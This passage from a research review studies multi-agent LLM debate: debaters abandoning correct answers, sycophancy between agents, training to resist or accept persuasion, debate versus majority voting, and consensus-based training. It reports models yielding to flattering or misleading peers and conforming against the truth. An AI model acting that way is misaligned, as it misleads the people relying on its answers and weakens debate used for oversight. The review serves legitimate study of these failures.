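| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

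The paper concludes that debate can do harm even when strong debaters outnumber weak ones. The best evidence is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points on every test. But three Llamas also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so Mistral's presence may explain only about half of the mixed group's loss. The losses for two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral were small enough to be due to chance.

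Across the groups, debaters changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. These harmful changes were more common in the second round than in the first, and most frequent when no peer shared the debater's answer. The counts include some answers that debaters would have changed without seeing any peers, since the experiment had no condition in which they reconsidered alone. More capable models were not consistently better at keeping right answers. On GSM8K, the strongest and weakest models both abandoned them much less often than Llama did.

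Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions about politics when they are paid for correct ones. The experimenters tried a version of this on the debaters. They changed the prompt to offer each debater a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with instructions to maximise its total payoff. They also removed the usual request to treat peers' solutions as "additional advice". Debaters abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

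The payoff may work on people because they already know the answer but have a reason to say something else. If a debater yields because it finds a bad argument convincing, telling it to be correct doesn't help it find the flaw. The debaters also never received any payoff, so the prompt tested an instruction rather than an incentive.

### Sycophancy between debaters

Research on sycophancy mostly concerns models that defer to their users. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to debate, defining sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job. A debater's job is to keep an accurate answer when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the arguments regardless of how polished or confident they sound.

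They propose three measures:

- The **disagreement collapse rate** covers questions on which the debaters first disagree and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these that do not end with every debater right.
- The **negative agreement rate** is how often a debater abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- The **sycophancy score** is a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-5-mini, which reads the exchange and judges whether a debater reasoned independently (0) or only echoed its peers (100).

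In debates between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on CommonSenseQA, 86.4% of disagreements "collapsed", meaning that the right debater gave in to the wrong one or that they never resolved the disagreement. For example, if one debater holds the correct answer of 595 for five rounds and the other holds 560, the disagreement counts as collapsed because the second debater was too stubborn. Because the rate combines these two errors, we can't tell from a high rate which one to fix.

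Across the debates on CommonSenseQA, groups with a higher sycophancy score also had a higher negative agreement rate (correlation 0.90). Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that debaters give up correct answers by echoing their peers rather than by reasoning. But the two measures are not independent, because the rating prompt lists as a sign of sycophancy changing a response to match others without independent reasoning. The prompts also limited debaters' explanations to 100 words, which left little room to show reasoning. The score also measures copying rather than error, since a debater that copied a correct answer would score just as high.

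To see how much agreeableness matters, Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker". They told the troublemaker to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, but didn't tell it to be stubborn or to object for the sake of it. They told the peacemaker to please the other agents even at the expense of the facts. The debaters were Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, and Llama 3.3 70B.

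Debates between two peacemakers did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, so that one model challenges wrong answers and another is willing to accept right ones. Their results only partly support this. Among three-member groups on CommonSenseQA, one peacemaker and two troublemakers did best, but when one Qwen model debated one Llama model on the same test, two troublemakers did best.

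The gains were also small. Accuracy in the Qwen–Llama debates ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% across 81 combinations of prompts, and was 81.00% with no such prompt. Even if the prompts made no difference, the best of 81 combinations would probably beat the ordinary prompt slightly by chance. The results show fairly clearly that telling debaters to flatter each other does harm, but they are weak evidence for any particular mixture. Debaters also became more sycophantic in later rounds, and Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three.

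### Telling a debater how to listen

Telling a debater to be open-minded should help if it tends to keep wrong answers, and telling it to stand firm should help if it tends to abandon right ones. Either instruction may also increase the opposite error.

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested the first kind of instruction. They put a belief and one of five levels of open-mindedness in each model's prompt, then showed the model a counter-argument. The beliefs concerned 46 ambiguous cases in professional ethics, such as whether selling someone an insurance policy counts as misconduct. People had already argued each case before a judge, and one side had won. At higher levels of open-mindedness, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini all changed their beliefs more often, both towards the winning side and away from it. The instruction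 made the models easier to persuade, but there was no sign that it made them better at judging which arguments should persuade them.

Bilgin and colleagues also gave very open-minded models the right answer to MMLU questions and had peers argue for a wrong one. The table shows how often the models abandoned the right answer.

| Model | One opponent | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% |
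| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Three opponents were less persuasive than one, although the difference for Llama could be due to chance. If the models were conforming, three should have been more persuasive. On the ethics cases, Phi-4 changed its position more often when facing larger groups, while Llama did so less often. One possible explanation is that the wrong answers to the MMLU questions were picked at random, so many of them were probably implausible however many peers supported them. The prompt also assigned the belief each model defended, which may not have been the answer the model would have chosen on its own.

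Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, told six models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments", then tried to mislead them over several turns. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 72.1%, but Qwen 2.5-7B's only from 39.2% to 41.8%.

The same study fine-tuned each model on 400 examples in which it had given in, to teach it to identify the persuasive tactic and keep its answer. Resistance reached 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 79.3% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 13.7%, below the 39.2% it achieved with the instruction alone.

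Every argument in these tests was misleading, so a model that ignored them all would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4o-mini became better at recognising bad arguments or began ignoring all arguments. A debater can follow the instruction as written only if it can identify which of its answers are correct. Otherwise, it will presumably maintain its wrong answers too.

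Huang and colleagues also tested whether models would be harder to mislead if they had to state their confidence with every answer, since people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more strongly. Stating their confidence made the models easier to mislead in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

Hao and colleagues' instruction to switch only for a concrete reason had a similar limitation, reducing beneficial switches slightly more than harmful ones. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested a more even-handed instruction, telling Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious and critical, accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information. On multiple-choice safety questions, the model then abandoned fewer right answers (81.1%, down from 94.2%) and kept fewer wrong ones (12.7%, down from 28.4%). On questions about academic and professional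 subjects, the instruction made almost no difference.

### Working the answer out again

Another remedy is to have a debater derive its answer again from scratch before it reads its peers' arguments. In principle this could reduce both errors, because the debater can check those arguments against its new derivation. If it gets 280 emeralds again, it has a reason to reject 560, and if it finds the extra subtraction, it will correct its answer before anyone objects.

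In ordinary peer debate, every debater already solves the problem alone in the opening round. The debaters in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* did this and still gave up right answers, but they did not solve the problem a second time. The closest evidence on the effect of a second attempt comes from Lee's experiment, in which extra room to reason helped Qwen3-4B correct many more wrong answers but also led it to give up a few more right ones. That model had no peers' arguments to read, so the experiment doesn't show how well a freshly derived answer would hold up against them.

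A visible derivation may also help a model resist wrong arguments simply by showing it what it answered before. Ni and Zou found that Qwen3.5-4B usually resisted a false majority only if it could see its earlier answer, which was always right in their test. If a model sticks to an answer because it sees that it has already given it, a wrong derivation should also make it harder to correct. Asking for the second derivation without showing the first might avoid this, though a model that misread the question once may well misread it again.

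### Limiting whom a debater reads

Instead of changing how debaters respond to arguments, a system can control which arguments reach them. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, do this with a method called DEAR. They wanted to avoid relying on debaters' stated confidence, which is often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. DEAR leaves the language models unchanged and works as follows:

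1. After each round, it measures how similar each pair of debaters is, both in their conclusions and in their reasoning.
2. It converts these similarities into an estimate of how much each debater will lean towards each peer, and how much uncertainty remains.
3. A small trained network decides, for every pair, whether one debater gets to read the other's response.
4. Another small network sets how random each debater's next response will be.

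Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together, with a reward that depends on whether the group's final answer is correct.

Three copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different persona, averaged 72.3% on four maths tests with DEAR, compared with 65.3% in ordinary peer debate and 65.2% with a majority vote and no debate. DEAR also used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, because the debaters read less. On a harder set of maths tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% with DEAR and 49.3% in ordinary debate.

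Isolating a debater from its peers shields it from their good arguments as well as their bad ones. If DEAR helped only by isolating debaters, isolating all of them should have worked just as well. Wu and colleagues tested this, along with letting every debater read every other, and both were less accurate than selecting which exchanges to allow. The network therefore seems to have let through some helpful exchanges, although the main results report only accuracy, not how often debaters gave way to wrong arguments or resisted right ones.

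It is less clear how the network can identify which exchanges will help. Its input measures how similar the debaters are, not whether they are correct, so it can't distinguish two debaters that make the same mistake from two that are both right. The network may have learned a useful general rule, such as that an isolated debater should not read a united majority's responses, without being able to identify whether the majority is wrong in a given debate.

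### Training on both kinds of appeal

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) proposed training a model to do both. Tan and colleagues extended this persuasion-balanced training and built DuET-PD, a test that measures both giving way to wrong arguments and resisting right ones.

DuET-PD contains 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 from SALAD-Bench, a safety test in which the correct option is the safe one. The model first answers a question alone. If it answers correctly, it receives three misleading appeals, one per turn, for a plausible wrong option; otherwise, it receives three appeals for the correct option. After each appeal, the experimenters ask the question again but leave this check out of the conversation, so the model does not see its interim answers. They repeat the process with seven styles of appeal. One only repeats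 the proposed answer, and the others add content such as reasons, evidence or an appeal to emotion. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the appeals in advance, so they do not respond to what the model says.

After three misleading appeals, GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its right answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. After three corrective appeals, it kept 14.7% of its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues write that it retained its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases, but that is a share of all questions, including those it got wrong at the start. It kept 48.9% of the answers it initially had right. It changed its answers much less often on the safety questions, abandoning 12.5% of right answers and keeping 73.7% of wrong ones.

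Tan and colleagues warn that newer open models are becoming more sycophantic. On safety questions, Qwen2-7B abandoned 44.1% of its right answers, and the later Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 75.1%. But the later model also accepted 65.8% of corrections, up from 32.8%, so it had become more likely to change its answers whether they were right or wrong. Mistral 7B changed in the same way between versions. Only Llama got worse at both, with Llama 3.1 abandoning more right answers and accepting fewer corrections than Llama 3.

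Supporting an answer with reasons did not make the models more selective about which answers they accepted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini accepted a bare assertion of the correct answer 78.1% of the time and of a wrong answer 32.2% of the time. Adding logical reasons or evidence raised both figures by about eight percentage points. This matches what Hao and colleagues found when they let GPT-4o read its peers' full reasoning. A bare assertion persuaded the smaller open models as well as anything else did.

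To reduce both errors, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a conversation so far, x, a preferred response, y₊, and a rejected one, y₋. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than each was in the original model. The constant β, here 0.1, determines how closely the trained model must stay to the original.

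Suppose the model has correctly answered 595 to the gem puzzle and then receives an appeal for 560. GPT-4o-mini writes a good rebuttal. In one training pair, this rebuttal is preferred to the model's own reply. In another, the rebuttal is already in the conversation and the preferred response is the answer 595. These are "resist" examples. If the model had answered 560 and received an appeal for 595, the preferred responses would be a reply that accepts the correction, and then the answer 595. Tan and colleagues call these "relent" examples. With three turns and seven styles of appeal, each question yields 42 pairs. The full set has 24,486 resist pairs, 22,722 relent pairs and 1,124 pairs that reward a correct first answer.

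They trained some copies on the full set and others without the relent pairs, then tested them on questions not used in training. The table gives results after three appeals, including those for smaller training sets.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers kept | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7% | 1.3% | 94.2% | 28.4% |
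| Resist only, a fifth of the data | 72.1% | 7.8% | 13.6% | 35.2% |
| Resist only, all the data | 6.6% | 85.7% | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| Resist and relent, a fifth of the data | 84.3% | 3.5% | 24.6% | 13.6% |
| Resist and relent, all the data | 73.5% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

When trained on all the resist data and no relent data, the model hardly ever yielded. On safety questions, it rejected nearly every correction. It would have scored higher than any other model on a test with only misleading appeals.

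The balanced training worked well on safety questions, where the model went from abandoning nearly all its right answers to abandoning 14.0%. It kept about as many wrong answers as before, but it had few of them, so that result is based on about 52 questions. On knowledge questions, it still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers.

The difference probably comes from what the model could learn. A model can often recognise a safe option without special knowledge, and training raised its accuracy on the safety questions before any appeal from 72.0% to 89.0%. On the knowledge questions, that accuracy stayed at about 37%. A model that does not know the chemistry or the law has little basis for choosing between two appeals that sound equally good, and examples of rebuttals to other questions do not teach it that knowledge.

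The relent examples may matter less than the comparison between the two full datasets suggests. On knowledge questions, resist-only training with a fifth of the data led to slightly fewer abandoned right answers and slightly fewer retained wrong ones than balanced training with all the data. On safety questions, it led to about as many abandoned right answers and somewhat more retained wrong ones. Much of the damage from resist-only training therefore came from doing too much of it. Relent examples make it harder to overshoot, which is useful if nobody knows in advance how much training is enough.

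In both the training and the test, a change counts as good if it ends at the correct answer. When an appeal favours the correct answer, the preferred response accepts it, even if the appeal only repeats the answer or plays on emotion. Which appeals the model should resist therefore depends on the answer key, and the data don't distinguish a sound argument from a worthless one for the same option. A model that learned this perfectly would accept the argument about multiples of 35 when it led to 595 and reject it when it led to 560, which it could do only if it already knew the answer.

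## Does revising through debate make answers more accurate?

During peer debate, models correct some wrong answers but also abandon some right ones, so accuracy improves only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. Debate also has to beat a method that needs less computation, in which several copies of a model answer independently and the most common answer wins. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that this vote alone was usually about as accurate as debate, and they proposed a mathematical explanation.

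### Why debate might leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues represent a debater's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The chance that the debater gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the debater reads the latest answers and, for each one, adds 1 to the matching count.

Suppose a debater working on the gem puzzle has a count of 3 for the right answer, 595, and 2 for 560. It has a 3/5 = 60% chance of answering 595. It then reads answers from four peers, each of which also has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 2.4 of them answer 595 and 1.6 answer 560, so the debater's counts become 5.4 and 3.6. Its average chance of answering 595 is 5.4/9, which is still 60%. (In the full model, the debater also counts its own previous answer, which doesn't change the average.)

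A single debate can still move the debater a long way:

| Peers who answer 595 | Probability | Debater's new chance of answering 595 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 77.8% |

The same cancellation happens with any numbers. If a debater's counts total S, its belief in the correct answer is p, and it reads n answers from debaters whose average belief is also p, its expected new belief is (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p. Choi and colleagues therefore conclude that a debater's expected belief in the correct answer does not change between rounds, as long as its belief equals the average belief of the debaters it reads.

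This makes the belief a martingale, like a coherent debater's confidence. But here the belief is the debater's actual chance of answering correctly, not its own estimate of that chance.

The condition holds for identical copies that all read each other. It can fail when debaters read only some of their peers, although Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly constant in one such arrangement. It also fails when debaters differ in ability. If our debater's four peers each had an 80% chance of being right, its chance would rise to 69% (6.2/9). A debater that starts at 80% (counts of 4 and 1) and reads four peers at 60% would fall to 71%. When all debaters start with the same total count and read everyone, the gains and losses cancel out across the group.

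### What happens to the vote

Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each member's average accuracy stays the same. If five copies of our debater vote immediately, each has a 60% chance of being right, and the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they first exchange answers once and update their counts, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time.

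The vote gets slightly worse because the copies now tend to make mistakes together. After the exchange, all five have the same new belief, which may be well below 60%. Voting works best when the debaters' errors are independent, and the exchange makes them less so.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give. If each copy had a 40% chance of giving the right answer, 595, and a 60% chance of answering 560, the majority would be right only 31.7% of the time.

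Choi and colleagues also prove that, if the right answer is the most probable one, a vote becomes nearly certain to select it as the number of debaters grows. Their general guarantee requires more than K/Δ² debaters, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points, that means more than 400 debaters, so the support for voting among five comes mainly from experiments.

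### What vote-counting leaves out

The theorem assumes that every answer adds the same amount to the count. A peer that explains why the 35 should be subtracted only once adds 1 to the count for 595, and so does a peer that says 595 must be right because it is a multiple of 35. A debater that understood the explanation should give it more weight than the second peer's argument.

Real models respond to arguments as well as to the number of debaters giving each answer. In Hao and colleagues' tests, a plausible false argument persuaded GPT-4o more often than a bare assertion did. Responding to arguments improves accuracy only if sound arguments persuade models more than unsound ones do. If both are equally persuasive, debate may produce larger changes of position without improving accuracy on average.

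The model also leaves out what a debater might work out for itself. If our debater checks its sum after reading its peers' answers and adds one extra count to 595, its average counts become 6.4 and 3.6, and its chance of being right rises to 64%.

But the check has to be reliable. If it supports 595 with probability q and 560 otherwise, the debater's new chance of being right is (5.4 + q)/10. This is above 60% only if q is above 60%, so the debater must be more reliable at checking answers than at first producing them. As with self-correction, this is more likely when the answer is easy to check.

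### How one good response could spread

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, using a different model of debate. They assume that each response comes from an underlying interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept. In their model, a debater reads the other responses and uses Bayes's rule to shift towards the interpretation that best explains them.

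In this model, one response can outweigh several others. Suppose a debater starts out thinking that the right reading of the gem puzzle and a wrong one, which subtracts 35 twice, are equally likely. Three peers answer 560 with little explanation, and each of their responses is 1.2 times as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. A fourth peer answers 595 and explains the clause about emeralds, and this response is 10 times as likely under the right reading. The odds become 10 / 1.2³, or about 5.8 to 1, in favour of the right reading. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, the three votes for 560 would outweigh the one for 595.

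Hu and colleagues conclude that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers if these conditions hold:

- The right interpretation is more likely than any other to produce the right answer.
- The question itself fits the right interpretation better than any other.
- Every debater initially gives every interpretation some chance of being right.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the debaters' responses are independent of each other.
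- At least one first response fits the right interpretation better than any wrong one.

The last condition makes debate look better simply by removing questions on which no debater has anything useful to contribute. In the vote-counting example, leaving out the cases in which all four peers are wrong raises the debater's average chance of being right from 60% to 60.7%, even though the debater still treats all answers equally.

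One good response may also not be enough. If each of the three wrong responses were 3 times as likely under the wrong reading, they would outweigh the good response by 27 to 10. The argument therefore also seems to need a limit on how convincing the wrong responses can be.

It is also doubtful that the debaters' answers are independent, because copies of a model often share mistakes and have all read the same text after the first round. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model of latent concepts and concludes that diverse responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, but correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception.

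Hu and colleagues tested debates of up to ten rounds among seven copies of a model. Debate scored higher than voting in 12 of 16 comparisons on four text-only tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests the ability to judge how well responses follow instructions. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.0% with debate and 81.8% with voting on reasoning problems from BIG-Bench. Many of the other differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

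The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about influence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutral regime, where similar debaters influence each other equally, and a corrective one, where an informative response can pull the others towards the truth. A correct answer can be present in either regime, but any gain in accuracy depends on debaters giving it more weight than wrong answers.

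### Debate and voting in experiments

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests covering arithmetic, medicine, formal logic, common sense and other subjects. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers. The rows without arithmetic are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and tests | One answer | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate | Vote without debate |
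|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

Voting was more accurate than debate for both models. Qwen's overall gap comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen's scores with the two methods were about equal. Llama did better with voting even when the arithmetic questions were left out. Both models were less accurate after five rounds of debate than after two.

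Voting and debate were about equally accurate with larger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and one round of debate scored within about a percentage point of each other on four tests. Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the debaters had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%), but the difference was only five questions.

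Whether debate scores higher than voting can depend on how the answers are extracted. Debaters write free text, so a program has to extract the final answer, and it can miss a correct one. With an earlier extraction method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When Choi and colleagues told debaters to mark their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the gains that earlier papers attributed to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract.

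Choi and colleagues also checked whether individual accuracy stayed constant across rounds, as their theorem predicts. They describe it as essentially flat, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

The published averages also seem to begin after the first exchange. A single Qwen model scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debaters averaged 54.0% in round one and stayed near 50% after that. If the averages do start after the first exchange, debate lowered accuracy at first and then had little effect. The vote-counting model doesn't predict this drop. One possible cause is that debaters had to read several solutions and reply within 512 tokens, which left limited room to recalculate.

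### A test with logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu and colleagues used puzzles in which each step has a definite answer. Every character is either a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either.

In one puzzle, exactly one of four characters is a spy. Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are both knights, so Olivia's statement is false and she is a knave. The fourth character, Peter, must be the spy.

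Three debaters first work alone to assign a role to every character. They then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion, each debater privately decides whether to change the role it assigned. At the end, they vote on every character's role. Researchers can therefore see which step an argument changed and whether the argument was valid. The main group was GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small models from 2025.

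The debaters' reasoning ability and the diversity of the group affected accuracy most, while the order of discussion and the visibility of confidence scores made little difference. Majority pressure made debaters less likely to correct errors on their own, though effective groups sometimes overturned a wrong consensus. The best predictor of improvement was whether debaters judged arguments by their validity.

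This is some of the better evidence that debate can do more than take a majority vote, at least when debaters can check each claim against explicit rules. However, the puzzles are close to an ideal case for debate. When the three debaters disagreed completely about a role, a supervisor such as GPT-5 could break the tie, so some of a group's success may have come from a stronger model outside the debate.

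Debate should also be compared with solitary review, in which each model reconsiders its answer without input from other models. Hao and colleagues found that majority votes were equally accurate after debate and after solitary review, so an improvement between the first and last rounds of a debate could come from the extra reasoning alone.

### Giving better answers more influence

If equal influence keeps average accuracy constant, debate might improve accuracy when right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tested this with an answer key. Once a debater gave the right answer, the experimenters kept that answer fixed for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Because this method needs the answer key, it shows what perfect selection could achieve rather than what debaters can do on their own. The same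 is true of early self-correction methods that used the key to decide when to stop.

They then replaced the answer key with the majority's answer. In one version, a debater kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each debater adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, but voting without debate scored 77%.

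*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tries two other remedies. The first starts the debate with more varied answers by sampling ten instead of five, then keeping five that include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer in the starting group rose from 79.2% to 91.0%.

Choosing a diverse group of answers may deprive the right answer of its majority. Suppose six of ten answers to the gem puzzle are 595, three are 560 and one is 630. A random group of five would contain three copies of 595 on average. A diverse group has to include 560 and 630 and might contain only two copies of 595, so debaters that mostly count votes could do worse. The paper's proof that diversity helps assumes that having more distinct answers never makes success less likely.

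Starting a debate from diverse answers is more accurate than an ordinary vote on most tests, but not on the full MMLU exam, where Qwen scored 74.3% with diverse starts and 76.4% with voting. The method also generates ten first answers, twice as many as a five-member debate, so a vote among all ten would be a fairer comparison.

The second remedy is to weight each answer by the debater's confidence. If debaters are more confident on average when they are right, expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. In our example, suppose each right answer adds 0.9 to the count for that answer and each wrong one adds 0.6. With average numbers of each, the debater's counts become 5.16 for the right answer and 2.96 for the wrong one, which gives it about a 64% chance of being right.

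The confidence scores models normally state would help much less, because they are nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Using GPT-4o's average scores from Hao and colleagues' experiment as weights would raise our debater's chance of being right from 60% to only 60.2%. If confidence were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, the weighting would make debate lower accuracy.

Confidence could instead determine when models debate. In Yoa and colleagues' method, a leader model answers alone and calls on a peer only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest low confidence. The peer first challenges the answer, and other peers can then support the leader if its confidence remains low. The method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

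Suppose the leader is unsure about 30% of questions, a peer gives a good response to half of these, and such a response raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points. This calculation assumes that peers' bad responses do no harm, which is a strong assumption given how often debaters accept wrong arguments. The method also can't correct errors the leader is confident about, and many errors in Vamosi and Forkert's debates were of this kind.

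### Training models to use a debate

Models could also learn to weigh their peers' answers better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

1. Each debater gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10.
2. In later rounds, it sees its peers' answers and scores before it answers again.
3. An answer key determines whether its answer is right. The debater earns a reward for being right and another for stating suitable confidence.
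4. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely.

The total reward is λ₁z + λ₂r, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the λs weight accuracy against calibration. The confidence reward, r, is proportional to z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w), where w is the stated confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1. Before scaling, a debater with 90% confidence gets −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. With 50% confidence, it gets −0.69 either way. A debater's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right.

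A comparison version rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the results with diverse starting answers in both trained versions.

| Model and test | Vote | Ordinary debate | Trained on correctness | Trained on correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
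| Llama, GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

Training on both rewards beat ordinary debate in every row, including on GPQA, which was not part of the training. The advantage over voting was small on MMLU and larger on GPQA. For Llama, the confidence reward made almost no difference on GSM8K or GPQA, so most of Llama's improvement on those two benchmarks seems to have come from learning to give correct answers.

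The voting scores apparently come from untrained models. Training may have improved the debaters' first answers, in which case a vote among trained copies would have been more accurate too. To isolate the effect of the debate, the researchers had trained Qwen models start from the untrained model's first answers. The trained debaters corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than untrained debaters did, so training had improved how they revised.

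Self-debate reinforcement learning, which appeared in January 2026, trains a single model both to solve problems alone and to make use of other solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, reads a selection of them as though they came from peers, and answers again. The reward depends on both the first answers and the later ones.

If most of the solutions a model reads in this kind of training are right, it can earn a high reward by copying the most common answer. Training rewards examining the reasoning more if the right answer is often in the minority. Including cases in which every solution is wrong would also teach the model to reject them all, provided that it sometimes finds the right answer itself.

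### Training on consensus

Both of these methods need questions with known answers, but post-training on debate consensus, proposed in September 2025, does not. Copies of a model debate a question, and the final answer that most of them give is treated as correct. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that led to that answer and less likely to produce reasoning that led to other answers.

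Consensus training can improve accuracy when the majority answer is usually right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It has an 80% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 30, so its expected score is 65%. If consensus training makes it always give its most likely answer, it will get all of the first 70 right and all of the other 30 wrong, raising its score to 70%.

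That is slightly less than the 70.8% that a vote among five untrained copies would achieve, although the trained model needs only one answer. The trained model could do better if what it learns on some questions carries over to others. For example, a model that learns to read clauses more carefully on the first 70 questions might then solve some of the last 30, although the training signal on those 30 still pushes it towards the wrong answer.

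Training also removes a useful warning. Before training, five copies would often disagree about the 30 difficult questions, which might prompt someone to check them. Afterwards, they would agree on every question.

Debate can produce the same kind of agreement before any training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the seven debaters tended to be either all right or all wrong by the second round, so someone without the answer key could not tell which by counting votes. If debate adds no information on average, its consensus may be a slightly worse label than a vote on the first answers, as in the example where accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.7%.

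The reward also affects how a debater treats disagreement. Suppose one debater correctly answers 595 and four answer 560. A reward based on an answer key favours the first debater for keeping its answer, but a consensus reward penalises it, however good its explanation. A debater trained with the consensus reward could learn to predict what the others will say and agree with them, which is the conformity the no-peer control was meant to detect.

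A separate check could identify some of the cases where the majority is wrong. Shu describes a classifier from other researchers that decides when a minority answer should replace the majority's, and 81.2% of its replacements were correct. Developers could use a classifier like this to reject doubtful labels, but training it requires examples where someone knows which side was right.

Consensus is therefore safest as a training signal on questions that the model usually gets right and that developers can sample and test against known answers. Oversight debate is meant for questions that people cannot check, where a shared mistake could remain in the training data unnoticed.

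## Should a debater keep, choose or give up its side?

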